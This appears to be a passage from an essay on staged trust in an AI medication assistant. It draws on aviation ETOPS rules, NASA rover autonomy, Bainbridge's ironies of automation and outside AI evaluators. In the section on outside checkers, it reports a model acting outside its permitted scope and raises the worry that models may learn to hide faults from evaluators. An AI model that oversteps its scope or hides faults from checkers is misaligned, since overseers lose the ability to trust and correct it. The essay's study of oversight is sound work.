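The alarm may be the weakest step, although it seems to have the best evidence behind it. Suppose the assistant wrongly stops the tablet once in 1,000 days, and the alarm misses one failure in 100. If these errors are independent, the assistant will wrongly stop the tablet without anyone noticing about once in 274 years.

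But the alarm needs a list of which tablets are due. If that list comes from the assistant, and the assistant misreads the label after an update, the missed tablet won't be on the list and the alarm won't sound. The alarm will miss every failure of this kind, so the family could expect one in less than three years. The laboratory tests wouldn't have revealed this, because the testers blocked the dispenser but didn't change the list.

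The supplier could have the pharmacist enter the schedule directly into the alarm, which can be a program simple enough for engineers to verify completely. The claim would then depend much less on how well a neural network reads labels. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar arrangement on the Mars rover Curiosity. While the rover drives, separate protection software checks its condition eight times a second and stops it if, for example, it tilts too far. The operators can then let it drive itself without trusting every decision it makes.

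The mother's questions about painkillers have no equivalent safeguard, because no simple device can check whether an answer is right. The daughter could therefore have good reason to stop checking the doses while still sending important questions to the pharmacist.

### What outside checkers can see

A household can't inspect a supplier's software or internal records, so it depends on outsiders for part of the evidence. Their work in 2026 was useful but limited. Britain's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes acted outside its permitted scope, which an ordinary customer would have struggled to discover. But METR warned the public not to treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as formal oversight.

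An evaluator who arrives shortly before a release may see only one version of a model for a few weeks. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and, with enough access, can also see how it trains its models, which incidents it records and whether it acts on warnings. Seeing these things could help with METR's worry that a model that shows fewer faults may have learned to hide them. But embedded evaluators depend on the company for access and may become friendly with the people they are judging. Their reports are worth more if the evaluators can publish without the company's permission.

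An independent auditor might check only whether a company does what it says. She could confirm that the chain tests every update on old prescriptions but not find out whether the test is any good. Her sample also limits what she can conclude. Suppose the assistant has a million conversations a month, and she reads 300 chosen at random and finds no dangerous advice. She can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 1 per cent of the conversations contain dangerous advice, but that could still be nearly 10,000 a month.

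Either of them could also examine the wrong thing, such as the developer's model without the pharmacy chain's instructions. The daughter needs to know which product, version and task they tested.

### Letting authority grow with evidence

The daughter can reduce her checking gradually. *A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2017), from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, suggests limiting what a system may do at first and relaxing the limits as it proves reliable. It compares this to the rules for twin-engined aircraft, which may fly further from airports as their engines prove reliable.

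Twin-engined airliners in the United States need special approval for any route that takes them more than 60 minutes of one-engine flying time from an adequate airport. The FAA, the aviation regulator, calls such flights "ETOPS" in its guidance *AC 120-42B* (2008). *ETOPS Redefined* (Chiles, 2007) reports that the regulator first allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977. In 1985 it set out how airlines could get permission for 120 minutes, which made North Atlantic routes available to twin-engined airliners.

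For approval up to 120 minutes, the FAA's *Appendix K* requires the world fleet of the same aircraft and engine combination to have at least 250,000 engine-hours of service, with no more than 0.05 in-flight shutdowns per 1,000 hours. A fleet with exactly that rate would have had 12 or 13 shutdowns in 250,000 hours, so the regulator accepts some failures but wants enough experience to measure how often they happen.

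In the FAA's *Airworthiness standards*, the next step is approval for 180 minutes, which normally follows at least a year of reliable flying at 120. The fleet also has to stay reliable. According to a training sheet from ARSA (2024), a trade association for aircraft repairers, it must maintain a rate of 0.02 for approvals up to 180 minutes and 0.01 for most approvals beyond that.

| Flying time to an airport on one engine | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance that the other engine stops on the way |
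|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.05 (to gain approval) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 hours | 0.02 (to keep approval) | About 1 in 17,000 |
| 5 hours | 0.01 (to keep approval) | 1 in 20,000 |

The last column is the flying time multiplied by the shutdown rate, assuming that the engines fail independently. The limits tighten enough that the risk falls slightly even as aircraft fly further from an airport. AIN's *Part 135 now under new ETOPS rule* (2007) reports that these flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Over the same period, the engine shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level.

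The daughter could treat the time between her checks in the same way. A fault that raises no alarm lasts half a day on average if she checks daily, and three and a half days if she checks weekly. To switch to weekly checks without her mother spending more days on the wrong tablets, she needs faults to be seven times rarer. With a blood thinner, several missed doses in a row may be much worse than the same number spread over a year, so faults would need to be rarer still.

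Hobbs and colleagues, including staff of NASA and the US Air Force's research laboratory, propose nine trust readiness levels for autonomous systems in space. At the lowest levels, the designer and then a tester must find the system's performance acceptable and understandable. From level 5, an operator must find it acceptable and understandable too, first in simulation and later in real use, including in conditions known to cause errors. At level 9, the whole community of operators accepts and understands the system.

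They also describe how operators can gain confidence by having a system decide what it would do without letting it act. NASA did this with AEGIS, software that chooses targets for a Mars rover to study. The team uploaded it to the rover Opportunity in 2009, almost six years into its time on Mars, when they could accept more risk. They had it do more and more of the planning before letting it make observations by itself. AEGIS later went into routine use on Curiosity, and NASA included it in the main mission of its newest rover, Perseverance.

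The trust levels measure whether people accept a system, and people can be wrong. All 26 participants in the staged fire followed the robot, including those who had just seen it perform poorly. Hobbs and colleagues therefore rate the technology's readiness on a separate scale, and treat high trust in an unready system as overconfidence. The ratings for the medicine assistant should also include the mother's, because the daughter could be satisfied with a system her mother can't understand.

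### Where the aircraft analogy fails

Staged delegation works best when each stage gives the machine longer without supervision, because the job stays the same and the machine's earlier record still counts. An engine does the same job three hours from an airport as one hour from it, and the assistant does the same job when the daughter moves from daily to weekly checks. A new kind of decision needs new evidence. If she next lets the assistant decide when to ring the nurse, she can learn very little from its record with tablets.

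Aircraft crews also know when an engine has stopped, but nobody may notice when an assistant gives a bad answer about painkillers. The assistant can therefore build up an excellent record because its errors are undercounted.

The greatest difficulty is that the software changes. Hobbs and colleagues summarise a readiness scale for machine learning that moves a system from level 9 back to level 7 after any change made following monitoring or user feedback. This is sensible, but if the supplier updates the assistant every month and the daughter restarts her count each time, she will never reach the three clean months she wants before she checks less often.

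The supplier could use the same method as NASA and run each new version alongside the old one for a month without letting the new one act. In 1,000 households where the machine dispenses medication four times a day, each version would make about 120,000 decisions. If they disagreed on 60 decisions, a pharmacist could review all 60. This would catch many of the errors that the update introduced, but not errors that both versions share. The supplier could also leave the dispensing software unchanged for a year and update only the conversation software, as long as the two are actually separate.

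### Can the person who stops checking still step in?

People can take a job back from a machine only if somebody can still do it. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation in factories and aircraft undermines this ability. She observed that skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may have become an inexperienced one. The operator has to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the work demands the most skill, and knows little about what the process has been doing because the machine was controlling it.

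Watching the machine is no easier. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making them write a log doesn't help much, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. She also calls it "an impossible task" for an operator to decide which decisions to accept from a machine the company installed because its judgement was better than his.

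The daughter could be in this position after two years. The doctor has changed three of her mother's eight medicines, and the daughter has never handled the new ones. If the assistant fails on a Friday night, she has to sort the tablets using a list she barely recognises.

Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The daughter could fill a pill box herself for one week every three months to stay familiar with the medicines, though practice can't prepare anyone for a fault that nobody has imagined. Strauch, who retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, writes in a tribute also called *Ironies of Automation* that a lack of manual practice contributed to an aviation accident. Strauch considers the problems Bainbridge described unresolved more than three decades later.

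Another reply is to design the system so that nobody has to take over. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, but notes that an aircraft in flight can't just stop. A course of blood thinners can't just stop either. The family could instead keep a week's supply of tablets, packed by the pharmacy, and replace it whenever a prescription changes. If the assistant failed, they would have a week to get help from someone who still had the skill.

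The family's backup depends on pharmacists keeping the skill themselves. Bainbridge reports a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have the same skills. If pharmacies also delegate this work to machines, the family's backup will gradually get worse, and no single household could prevent it.

Bainbridge's objection is stronger against half-hearted supervision than against full trust. A daughter who still glances at the log every night after a year without errors gets little protection from it, though she may feel safe. She would probably be safer if she stopped reading it and used some of the time to test the alarm, replace the tablets in the drawer and practise filling the pill box. Bainbridge says that people who must notice a rare event quickly need artificial help, "if necessary even alarms on alarms".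 She adds that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in.

### Should some tasks stay with people?

Even a machine that met all these conditions might not be the right one to make every decision. The Conversation describes an elderly person who wants to go for a walk but can't safely leave the house alone. A system that looks after her could let her go, stop her, or tell a carer or relative, though her privacy may limit whom it can tell.

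Even if a machine would decide whether to lock a woman in as wisely as her daughter would, there is still a good reason not to let it do so on its own authority. Locking the door takes away the woman's freedom, so she should be able to argue with a person who can change the decision and has to answer for it. That person needs the time and knowledge to overrule the machine, because someone who approves whatever it recommends isn't really hearing her case.

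Other tasks are valuable partly because of who does them. When the daughter rings every evening to ask about the tablets, her mother may care much more about the call than the reminder. If the assistant takes over the reminders and the calls stop, her mother loses something that a better assistant couldn't replace. The daughter therefore has a reason to keep ringing, even if the assistant manages the tablets.

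A rule that only people may provide care would harm those who have nobody to provide it. It would also override the wishes of people who prefer a machine for some tasks, such as a man who would rather have a robot help him wash than a stranger. Relatives may also want different things from the person receiving care. A daughter may love her evening calls with her mother when her mother would rather watch television, so if the mother is able to decide which tasks to keep with people, the choice should be hers.
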